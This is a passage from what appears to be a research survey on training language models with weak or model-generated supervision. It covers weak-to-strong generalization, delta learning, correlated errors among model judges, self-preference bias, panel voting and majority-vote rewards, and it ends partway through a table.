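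The labeler also has trouble with responses unlike those it trained on. In most of these experiments, it labeled a fixed collection of responses. When Afzali and colleagues instead had a student with 3 billion parameters write new responses throughout training, the student beat its fine-tuned version 55.1% of the time on dialogue and 46.2% on summaries. With a different reward model, the figures were 85.3% and 66.9%. Both the labeler and that reward model have about half a billion parameters, so size can't explain the difference. Afzali and colleagues attribute the labeler's weaker results to the student's new responses, which differed from the older ones the labeler had trained on.

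### Weak-to-strong generalization

Training a strong model on a weak model's labels became a research topic in 2023, when Burns and colleagues at OpenAI named it weak-to-strong generalization. They wanted an experiment that resembles a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. As *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts, a GPT-4-level model trained only on a GPT-2-level model's predictions recovered a substantial fraction of the performance gap between the two. For example, if the weak model scored 60% on a test and the strong model scored 80% after training on correct labels, a score of 70% after training on weak labels would recover half the gap.

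Burns and colleagues studied classification and reward modeling rather than writing, and found that weak labels remained noticeably worse than human labels. Tao and Li got a more favorable result, which they believe is due to a better measure. They scored the student models' written answers instead of counting agreement with noisy human preferences. But their scoring has the weaknesses described above, so their result isn't strong evidence that the gap between weak and human labels has closed.

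Later work has mostly tried to explain why the student doesn't simply copy its teacher's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* groups earlier explanations by the advantage they attribute to the student: it can represent more than the teacher, its training discourages complicated solutions more strongly, or training stops before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. But large studies of distillation have found that the student eventually stops outperforming its teacher as the number of teacher-labeled examples grows.

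Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make the first of these explanations exact for a simple kind of student, one that finds the closest match to its labels among a limited set of functions. Let $e$ be the labeler's error and $Pe$ the part of that error that the student is able to represent. The student's average squared error is then

$$A + \lVert Pe \rVert^2$$

where $A$ is the error it would have even with perfect labels. The rest of the labeler's error disappears in training. In one of their examples, the labelers have an average squared error of 5 in two different scenarios, but the student ends up with an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other. A labeler's accuracy therefore doesn't determine how much a student can learn from it.

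Li and Cai also prove that unlabeled data isn't always enough to determine which scenario applies. They construct two cases in which the labelers and the trained students give exactly the same answers, but a student is better than its labeler in one case and worse in the other. Telling the cases apart takes some correct labels, though possibly not many. The proofs assume that training on a combination of two sets of labels produces the corresponding combination of the two students, so they don't cover a language model when all its parameters are trained.

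A strong student may still learn a weak model's errors when those errors are easy to learn, a risk that Burns and colleagues identified. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) warns that deliberate misalignment in the weak model could pass to the student in the same way, but doesn't test this. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* has the weak model write critiques instead of labels because its labels on hard tasks may be systematically wrong.

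### Preferring a weak answer to a weaker one

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) found that a student can improve by learning to prefer one weak model's answers to those of a still weaker model. The paper hypothesizes that the preferred answer can be worse than the student's own, as long as it is better than the rejected answer in some way that the student can extend.

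The DPO loss suggests why this might work. It depends only on $h(y_w) - h(y_l)$, where $h(y)$ is how much training has changed the log-probability of answer $y$. Weaknesses that both answers share affect both terms and should roughly cancel, while the qualities that distinguish the better answer remain. Supervised fine-tuning has no rejected answer to subtract, so the student learns the weaknesses too.

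Geng and colleagues first removed answers from a popular collection of model-written answers if they came from models about as strong as the ones being trained, or stronger. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the rest in two ways. Training it to imitate the preferred answers lowered its average score over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while training it to prefer those answers to the rejected ones raised the average to 64.5.

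The answers in this experiment were weak, but GPT-4 had ranked them, so the preferences still came from a strong judge. A second experiment used no judge. Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B answered the same 50,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the larger model to prefer its own answers. As a control, they also trained it with the preferences reversed.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Average over eight benchmarks |
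| --- | --- |
| None | 63.9 |
| Imitating its own answers | 62.7 |
| Preferring its own answers to the smaller model's | 64.3 |
| Preferring the smaller model's answers to its own | 63.2 |

The student gained only 0.4 points, but it wrote every preferred answer itself, so none was better than what it could already write. With the pairs reversed, it lost 0.7 points, so the gain doesn't come from preference training in general.

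### Why the difference can point toward the truth

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method for sorting inputs into two classes. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers, and its correct class depends on which side of a plane it falls. A direction $\theta^*$ perpendicular to the plane represents the correct rule. The student $\theta_0$, the better teacher $\theta_c$ and the worse teacher $\theta_r$ are also directions, and the accuracy of each depends only on its angle to $\theta^*$. Accuracy falls linearly from 100% at zero degrees to 50%, the same as guessing, at 90 degrees, so a student that is 80% accurate is off by 36 degrees.

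For each input, the student learns to prefer the better teacher's label to the worse teacher's. If the labels agree, the two parts of the update cancel and nothing changes. Averaged over all inputs, the student moves in the direction

$$v = \theta_c - \theta_r$$

with both teachers scaled to length one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the three models' angles to $\theta^*$. The part of $v$ that points toward the correct rule is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the better teacher really is more accurate, however bad both may be.

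The update also contains the difference between the teachers' errors, which may reinforce the student's own. Let $s$ be the overlap between that difference and the student's error. Training helps at first if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, s$$

Suppose the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. The cosines are about 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, so the left side is about 0.096 and $s$ must be below about 0.12. In many dimensions, two random errors are nearly perpendicular, so $s$ is close to zero. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly chosen teacher pairs with these accuracies would improve the student.

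The theorem guarantees an improvement, but it can be tiny. If the errors of all three models are exactly perpendicular, the best accuracy the student can reach by moving along $v$ is about 80.2%. The difference between the teachers gives the direction to move but not the distance, and a student that keeps moving past the best point eventually ends up pointing along $v$ itself, with an accuracy of about 57%.

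Real models also don't make random errors. They learn from overlapping data, so a teacher's errors may resemble the student's. This can make training harmful if the better teacher's errors resemble the student's more than the worse teacher's do. In the same example, training hurts the student from the first step if the better teacher's errors have a correlation above about 0.25 with the student's and the worse teacher's have none. If both teachers' errors are equally correlated with the student's, the update still helps because the shared part largely cancels.

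### Extrapolation without a stopping point

A deliberately simple experiment by Geng and colleagues shows how far a model can surpass the examples it is trained on. They defined a better answer as one with more bold headings. When asked to include bold sections, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 5.9 headings per answer. They then trained it on answers with only two or three.

| Training | Headings per answer |
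| --- | --- |
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| Preferring three headings to two | 81.1 |
| Preferring two headings to three | 1.1 |
| Preferring one answer with three headings to another with three | 6.1 |

Training the student to imitate the examples moved it toward them, as expected. Training it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two made it use far more than three, until it was turning nearly every word into a heading. This was an enormous success by the definition used in training, but the answers became almost unreadable.

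The data showed that three headings were better than two but not that this was because two were too few, so the student could learn only that more were better. The same could happen with length, confidence or caution, each of which may improve an answer up to a point and then make it worse. In a real application, researchers would need an independent measure of quality to know when to stop.

### Matching a recipe that uses much stronger models

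The most practical test started from an unfinished version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Its developers had built their preference data by collecting answers from strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and having GPT-4o score the answers. The scoring alone cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but had Qwen2.5-3B write every preferred answer and Qwen2.5-1.5B write every rejected one, without a judge.

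The student's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, while with the original data it reached 63.0. Geng and colleagues took the 63.4 from the best of five runs, following a similar practice by Tülu's developers, so the two methods are best treated as equal.

Whether this counts as learning from weaker models depends on the skill:

| Benchmark | Preferred writer (3B) | Rejected writer (1.5B) | Student before | Student after |
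| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 63.1 | 41.6 | 31.2 | 42.6 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 77.7 | 66.2 | 76.0 | 83.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.0 | 44.2 | 71.3 | 78.6 |
| PopQA (recalling facts) | 15.7 | 15.4 | 29.6 | 31.7 |
| Average of all 11 | 57.5 | 45.8 | 57.2 | 63.4 |

Both writers were much better than the student at competition mathematics, so some of the gain may be ordinary learning from a stronger model. Instruction following is a clearer example of delta learning, because the student was better than both writers and still gained 7.3 points. Pairs from two Llama models gave another clear example. They raised the student's accuracy on arithmetic word problems from 76.0% to 81.5%, although the preferred writer solved only 75.7%. Factual recall improved the least of the four skills in the table. The two writers were almost equally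 bad at it, so their answers contained little contrast to learn from.

The gap in quality between the preferred and rejected answers mattered more than the quality of the preferred answers. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. The student improved more as the gap grew to about 0.55 points, after which the improvement leveled off. Once the model writing the preferred answers was about as good as the student, using a better one added little. Preferring the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model even made the student worse. The researchers suspect that training lowered the probability of both answers, which is harmful when both are much better than the student's own.

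Other studies have had mixed success with the method. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open family of models, reports that further training to imitate reasoning written by Qwen3-32B made the model worse. Pairing the same reasoning with worse answers and training with DPO produced a useful signal. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), pairs from models with 7 and 3 billion parameters improved a student's reasoning about as much as pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, sorted by whether the final answer was correct. But *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports disappointing results with answers from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B. In six comparisons, the average change across seven benchmarks ranged from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 1.6.

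### Where the direction comes from and when it misleads

No one judged the individual answers in the Tülu experiment, but the researchers did supply the information that the larger model is better. They knew this because larger models from the same family usually do better on benchmarks, and people chose those benchmarks and wrote many of the correct answers. The rule doesn't have to hold for every pair. GPT-4o agreed with the rule on 80.5% of pairs, and using GPT-4o's own labels instead gave a slightly lower average, 62.9 rather than 63.4.

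A single ranking of two models can't be right about every quality, though. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model is better overall than the 1.5-billion one but easier to jailbreak, which means tricking a model into giving answers it should refuse. It resisted 57.6% of such attempts on average, and the smaller model resisted 71.1%. After the student learned to prefer the larger model's answers, its resistance fell from 90.1% to 74.7%. Geng and colleagues think the student learned from the difference between the two models, which ran in the wrong direction for jailbreak resistance.

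That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Jailbreak resistance also fell with Tülu's original data, to 79.1%, and with the Llama pairs, to 82.0%, even though the preferred Llama model was harder to jailbreak than the rejected one. All three sets used the same prompts, which may not have brought out differences in safety. Under either explanation, the gain in the average score hid an important drop in jailbreak resistance.

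The method can correct a factual error only when the better writer makes it less often than the worse one. If both writers wrongly say that Mercury has the shortest day, their answers don't differ on that point, so training does little to correct the same error in the student. If only the better writer makes the error, training pushes the student toward it. Knowing which writer is better overall doesn't show which is more accurate on a particular fact.

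## How often labeler and student make the same mistakes

A labeler can correct a student's mistake only if it doesn't make the same mistake itself, and the two models' accuracies don't show how often they share mistakes. Two models that each fail half of a test may fail the same half or opposite halves. A labeler that judges answers by comparing them with its own will miss many of the student's errors if they fail the same half, and will object to all of them if they fail opposite halves.

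### Measuring overlap beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong. It depends on accuracy even when the models' errors are unrelated. If each model is 90% accurate, they are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If each is 50% accurate, they agree on 50%.

Error consistency, a measure that Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, removes the agreement expected by chance. If the models' accuracies are $a_1$ and $a_2$ and their raw agreement is $c$, then

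$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2), \qquad k = \frac{c - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two models that each get 30 of 100 questions wrong, 15 of them in common, are both right or both wrong on 70% of the questions. Chance alone would give 58%, so their error consistency is 0.12/0.42, or about 0.29.

This measure ignores which wrong answer each model gives. If one model says that Mercury has the shortest day and another says Mars, error consistency counts them as agreeing, although anyone comparing the answers would notice a problem. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore proposed chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA, for multiple-choice questions. It has the same form:

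$$\kappa_p = \frac{c^p_{\text{obs}} - c^p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c^p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here the observed agreement is the chance that the models choose the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. For a single question it is the sum of $p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$ over the options $o$, and CAPA averages this over all questions. The expected agreement describes two unrelated models that put the same average probability, $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, on the correct option and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. With $m$ options per question, it is

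$$c^p_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}$$

Removing this amount adjusts for accuracy, so two unrelated models score zero whether they are right 50% or 90% of the time. Suppose the two models with 30 errors each answered four-option questions and put all their probability on one option per question. Their expected agreement is 0.52. CAPA is 0.38 if they chose the same wrong option on all 15 questions that both got wrong, and 0.17 if they did so on only five. Error consistency is 0.29 in both cases.

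The chance baseline treats all questions as equally hard, so part of a positive score could come from hard questions that every model tends to get wrong. Goel and colleagues checked and found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

### False agreement

For a labeler that accepts or rejects claims, the costly event is false agreement, in which both models accept the same false claim. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the rate of false agreement as

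$$FA = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{p_1 p_2\,(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. False agreement can't exceed the smaller of the two error rates, since both models can't accept more false claims than the better one does. The share of the better model's errors that the other exposes by disagreeing is

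$$C = 1 - \frac{FA}{\min(p_1, p_2)}$$

With error rates of 10% and 5%, the same two models can be very useful to each other or of no use at all:

| Error correlation | False claims both accept | Better model's errors exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 0% |

The correlation can't reach 1 here because the error rates differ. At the maximum possible correlation, the worse model accepts every false claim that the better one accepts, plus an equal number of others.

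These figures describe a fixed list of false claims. In training, the student writes the claims, and it will mostly write those it would accept. If the student is the model with the 10% error rate, the relevant number is the share of its errors that the labeler also accepts, $FA/p_1$. This share is 5% if the errors are independent, 25% at a correlation of 0.3 and 50% at the maximum correlation. So at a correlation of 0.3, a labeler that catches 95% of the false claims in a benchmark might catch only 75% of the ones this student writes. Gorbett and colleagues tested only fixed claims, and warn that errors may be more correlated when one model checks another's writing.

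### Which models fail alike

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It used the recorded answers of 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 open models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, pairs of models chose the same one 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%.

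Some of this agreement comes from shared origins. Among the Hugging Face models, a shared developer was associated with 6.6 points more agreement on wrong answers, and a shared base architecture with 7.6 points more. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added 5.5. More accurate models made more similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. Company names can also be an unreliable guide to how similar two models are. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

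Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models had higher CAPA scores on both benchmarks. Since CAPA adjusts for accuracy, the trend doesn't come from good models agreeing on correct answers. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a preliminary check suggested that changing the architecture might not be enough to reverse it.

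Nobody has established why this happens. Developers train on much of the same public text, and better models may all learn its misconceptions. Whatever the cause, a laboratory that wants a labeler as capable as its strong student has to choose from models that tend to share more errors with the student than weaker models share with each other.

### Similar judges and similar teachers

When a model's answers serve as the answer key, a student gets credit for repeating that model's mistakes. Kim and colleagues graded models this way. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and the student on 60. They are both right on 55 and give the same wrong answer on 12, so the judge's key gives the student 67 points instead of 60. A student better than the judge scores too low, because the key marks it wrong wherever it alone is right. In the real data, judges systematically overrated models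 less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. The overrating was especially large for weaker models from the judge's own company.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-form answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key, on 8,707 hard questions. They measured similarity separately, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice questions, 51% to 41%.

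Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. The higher scores are partly deserved, since accurate models resemble accurate judges. But after controlling for the judged model's accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, and similarity affected small judges the most. Excluding a judge's own answers from a comparison therefore doesn't remove the bias.

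The same paper examines how similarity affects what a student learns. It uses the weak-to-strong setup of Burns and colleagues, with a weak supervisor that first trains on correct labels for the task. Goel and colleagues used four weak models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, three students with 7 to 9 billion, and 15 language tasks. The averages were:

| Model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Student before training | 75.1% |
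| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Right whenever the supervisor or the student above is right | 89.2% |

The supervisor was weaker only in size, since training on the task had made it more accurate than the untrained student. The student could therefore learn from it as from any more accurate labeler. But the student ended up better than its supervisor, and the last row shows that the supervisor was right on some questions that even a student trained on correct labels got wrong.

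Students gained more on tasks where their errors were less similar to the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35, still statistically significant, after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models. Students trained on the supervisor's labels correctly answered 42% of the questions that the supervisor got right but students trained on correct labels got wrong. Goel and colleagues interpret this as knowledge passed on by the supervisor, though a second training run with correct labels would probably also have fixed some of these errors.

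All of this evidence is correlational. A causal test would have to make one model's errors less similar to another's without changing the first model's ability, which Goel and colleagues call an open problem.

### Do judges favor their own answers?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own answer more than the answer's quality justifies. Judging its own answer is the extreme case of judging a similar model's, and self-preference matters most when a student labels its own answers. It is hard to measure because a judge that prefers its own answer may have written the better one.

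Mahbub and Feng (2026) avoided that problem in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* by using reading questions with known answers. Five models answered the questions and gave reasons, then judged pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. The three larger models were better judges overall but much worse when the wrong answer was their own. DeepSeek-V3 beat other models in 66% of comparisons when scored against the known answers and in 73% when it judged them itself.

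Style was part of the cause of self-preference. Replacing two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognize the answer as its own, and less likely to prefer it when it was wrong. Mahbub and Feng then had the judge rewrite the other model's answer in its own style. The bias got worse, though they had expected it to disappear. With no difference in style left, the judge apparently chose the conclusion it agreed with. Rewording can't remove that part of self-preference, because the judge is repeating the mistake that produced the answer.

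Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, questioned whether it matters much that a judge wrote the answer it is judging. A model that answered a question wrongly probably finds it hard, so it will be a poor judge of any answer to that question, whoever wrote it. As a control, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much the judge's preference changed. When they repeated four earlier studies, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. With the control, about half of the results were still statistically significant.

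The bias that remained after the control varied by task and model. On math problems, it was nearly zero for most models. On general-knowledge questions that Qwen2.5-72B had answered wrongly, the model gave its own answer an average 62% chance of being better than a superior one, and 19 percentage points of that remained after the control. For the smallest Qwen model, the figures were 54% and 3 points. The Qwen2.5-72B result came from only 50 questions, but larger models often had more bias left after the control.

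For self-labeling, the uncorrected figure matters more than the corrected one, because a student that prefers its own wrong answer 62% of the time gets bad labels on those questions whether the cause is favoritism or confusion. Disguising who wrote an answer can help with favoritism, but fixing confusion requires giving the judge better information.

Other 2026 studies disagree about how common favoritism is, and much of the disagreement comes from how they measure it. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared answers that two other models had scored as about equally good. Of 20 judges, eight favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers and three showed no clear bias. The baseline was how often the judge picks a given answer when neither is its own, averaged over many models. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own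 answer 31 points more often than the baseline, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 23 points less often. Because the baseline is an average over many models, it can't separate favoritism from a liking for a style that the judge happens to write in.

A cleaner method is to have several judges assess the same answer and check whether the model that wrote it judges it differently from the others. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) did this with answers based on supplied documents, including some answers with errors that the researchers had induced. The share of errors that judges flagged in their own model's answers was 0.5 percentage points lower than the share the other two judges flagged, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points lower to 1.7 higher. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten recent judges scored their own answers anywhere from 1.09 points higher to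 0.90 points lower than other models' answers, and the apparent self-preference disappeared once controls were applied.

But *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found self-preference in every judge it tested on medical answers, using a method that also compares how different judges rank the same answer. One GPT judge, Terra, ranked its own answers above 93.7% of the competing ones, although its raw scores made it look biased against itself by 0.75 points on a five-point scale. The paper relies on rankings because judges differ in how strictly they score.

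These results are compatible if self-preference affects judgments of overall quality more than the detection of specific errors. Induced errors are also an easier test, because the judge's own model didn't make them. If a model wrongly answers that Mercury has the shortest day, it might easily detect a date that someone changed in that answer and still approve the claim about Mercury. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* tested judges on repairs that models had written. A large model judged its own repairs about as well as a separate judge did, while a small one struggled to pick the better of its own repairs.

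### Choosing a peer from another family

Related models share more errors, so it seems sensible to take the labeler from a different family than the student. Another reason is that judges favored models from their own family, even after adjusting for quality, in earlier studies cited by *Who Judges Matters* (2026). The question is how many more errors switching families would expose.

Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on the same true and false claims. To compare families, they obtained each model's judgments by applying a probe, a simple classifier trained to separate true claims from false ones, to its internal activations. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, while a logistic probe fits the boundary between them directly.

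| | Same family | Different families |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mass-mean probe: error correlation | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Mass-mean probe: false agreement | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic probe: error correlation | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Logistic probe: false agreement | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Correlation fell with both probes, but false agreement fell by less than a percentage point with one and didn't fall at all with the other. This follows from the formula. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, a correlation of 0.36 gives a false agreement of 9.8%, of which 4 points would occur even if their errors were independent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces false agreement to 8.2%, but it rises back to 9.5% if the less similar peer accepts 25% of false claims instead of 20%.

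In the real comparison, two of the families contained only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average, which made pairs from different families look worse. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, false agreement with the logistic probe was 8.4% both for pairs from the same family and for pairs from different families. The one-point advantage with the mass-mean probe remained, but it was no longer statistically significant among models of similar size.

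Individual pairs differed far more than families did, with false agreement ranging from 0.5% to 29%. Choosing a peer by its developer is therefore a poor substitute for testing it. A few hundred claims with known answers would show both its accuracy and its overlap with the student, and Gorbett and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the overlap that requires no labels. On average, the second model in a pair exposed only about two-fifths of the better one's errors. The models' own yes-or-no verdicts produced 13.3% false agreement, compared with 9.1% for mass-mean probes that accepted claims equally often, mainly because the verdicts were less accurate.

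### How many votes a panel is worth

If one peer misses too much, several might do better. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would soon become very reliable as judges were added. Correlated errors limit this gain, and a standard formula from survey statistics shows by how much.

Let each of $n$ judges make errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and let every pair of judges have error correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average error is

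$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big)$$

An average over $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent judges would have variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven developers. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Five judges with the same correlation would be worth almost 2.0 votes, and adding more judges could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

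The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456, which reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.9 independent votes.

In some of these shared errors, the judges may be disagreeing with the annotators, since the datasets include sentences that people read differently. But the panel was worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, and 2.0 on RewardBench, where the judges chose the better of two answers. Kohli also tried weighting the judges by accuracy and estimating their error patterns, but the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap to what independent judges would achieve.

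Mixing developers helped little here too. The average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for other pairs. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A majority vote can beat every individual judge even when the judges often make the same mistakes. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had seven models from different developers check product descriptions, each with three different prompts. The 21 resulting judges had an average error correlation of 0.36, making them worth about 2.6 independent votes, but their majority was still more accurate than any single judge. Panels of three judges were right 91.8% of the time when they combined three models with one prompt each, and 89.9% when they used one model with three prompts.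 An expert who reviewed 100 of the unanimous verdicts found no reason to overturn any. Unanimity was much more reliable than in Kohli's experiment, probably because it is easier to tell whether a product is silver than whether one sentence contradicts another.

Picking the best judge also requires correct labels. A lab without them can't know which of its nine models to trust, so using a panel protects it from choosing a bad one.

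### When peers solve the problem themselves

The most favorable evidence for panels comes from problems with many possible answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), Qwen3-235B wrote 12 answers to each problem. Four models from different developers, including Qwen3-235B, then solved the problem once each without seeing those answers, and their most common solution determined which of the 12 to keep. Liu compared this method with trained verifiers, including process reward models, which score a solution step by step after training on labeled examples.

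| How the answer was chosen | Competition math (AIME 2024) | MATH-500 | Graduate science (GPQA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B scores its own answers | 30.0% | 93.2% | 26.3% |
| Its most common answer | 36.7% | 95.2% | 33.3% |
| Process reward model, 72 billion parameters | 50.0% | 94.6% | 32.3% |
| Four-model consensus | 56.7% | 96.6% | 35.9% |
| Best possible choice | 56.7% | 98.6% | 53.0% |

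The consensus clearly beat the process reward models on MATH-500, but its lead over the larger of them in science was within the noise. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 20-point gain over the model's most common answer amounts to six problems. Another trained verifier, which scores whole solutions, matched the consensus on AIME 2024 and was one point behind on MATH-500.

Unlike most experiments on shared errors, this one tested the selection of a student's own answers, which makes it more relevant to training. Some of the gain could have come from peers on the panel that were stronger than the student. However, Liu also compared panels of equal size and average accuracy, and those made up of different models beat repeated attempts by one model by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024. When Liu used consensus as a training signal, it recovered most of the gain from correct labels.

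Errors had a correlation of 0.68 between repeated attempts by one model, 0.52 between different models from the same family, and 0.47 between models from different families. Most of the reduction came from using a second model, even one from the same family.

These correlations are no lower than Kohli's, so independence can't explain why the panel did so much better. The difference is in how often models that fail together give the same wrong answer. Two models that are both wrong on a three-label task have a good chance of choosing the same wrong label, but on a math problem they can give many different wrong numbers, so the correct answer can win with only two votes out of four.

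Liu captures this with a rate $s$, the probability that a model's wrong answer is the one that other mistaken models also tend to give. A panel of $M$ models unanimously gives that wrong answer with probability

$$s^M \times P(\text{all } M \text{ are wrong})$$

Suppose all four models fail on 20% of problems. If $s$ is 0.2, they all agree on the same wrong answer in only 0.03% of cases, but if $s$ is 0.8, the figure is 8%. A method that checks only for agreement can't detect these errors, so they put a lower limit on the error rate of the unanimous verdicts.

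The measured floor was zero on AIME, 0.4% on MATH-500, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with up to ten options per question. These are percentages of all questions, and the panel was unanimous on only some of them, so the risk in accepting a unanimous answer was higher. Unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, 76.9% on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro. In the GPQA cases that Liu inspected, the models had all applied the same convention, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required another.

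### Mistakes that come from shared instructions

Models can also share errors because they receive the same incomplete material. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, had four open models search 15,600 annual company reports for numerical limits that lenders had set, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. All four read the same selected passages and followed the same rules. The passages at first left out attachments, where loan agreements often appear. When Gun included them, the share of reports in which each model found limits rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points. Disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points, so comparing their answers would have given almost no sign that all four had been missing limits.

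Gun then had models from Anthropic and OpenAI read a sample of the reports in full. About 5% of the reports in which all four models had found no limit did contain one. All 16 such misses in the sample resulted from a shared rule, such as which passages the models received or what the prompt told them to record, rather than from the models overlooking a clause they had received.

A shared scoring guide can have a similar effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of judge and found that the two kinds made correlated errors. Even with more effort, the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors made by one of these other judges. The paper lists several possible reasons, including an overly literal reading of the guide, conventions that the guide left out and similar training, but its data can't separate them.

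Some mistakes that a student and its labeler share therefore don't depend on which models they are. If both read the same excerpt and the answer is on the next page, a labeler from another model family will probably approve the student's wrong answer, while a copy of the student that reads the whole document could correct it.

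## Agreement among a model's own answers as a reward

A majority vote among several models can correct a mistake that only one of them makes. A similar vote is possible with a single model if it answers the same question many times. Wang and colleagues introduced this method, called self-consistency, in 2022 and found that the most common final answer is right more often than a single attempt. A majority-vote reward uses the method for training. It treats the student's most common answer as correct and gives each attempt 1 if it ends in that answer and 0 if it doesn't.

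Suppose a student answers two questions 16 times each. One question is how many diagonals a hexagon has (9), and the other is which planet has the shortest day (Jupiter). In both cases, 10 of the 16 attempts agree. GRPO would compute these advantages from the vote and from the true answer:

| Question | Answer | Attempts | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from the true answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
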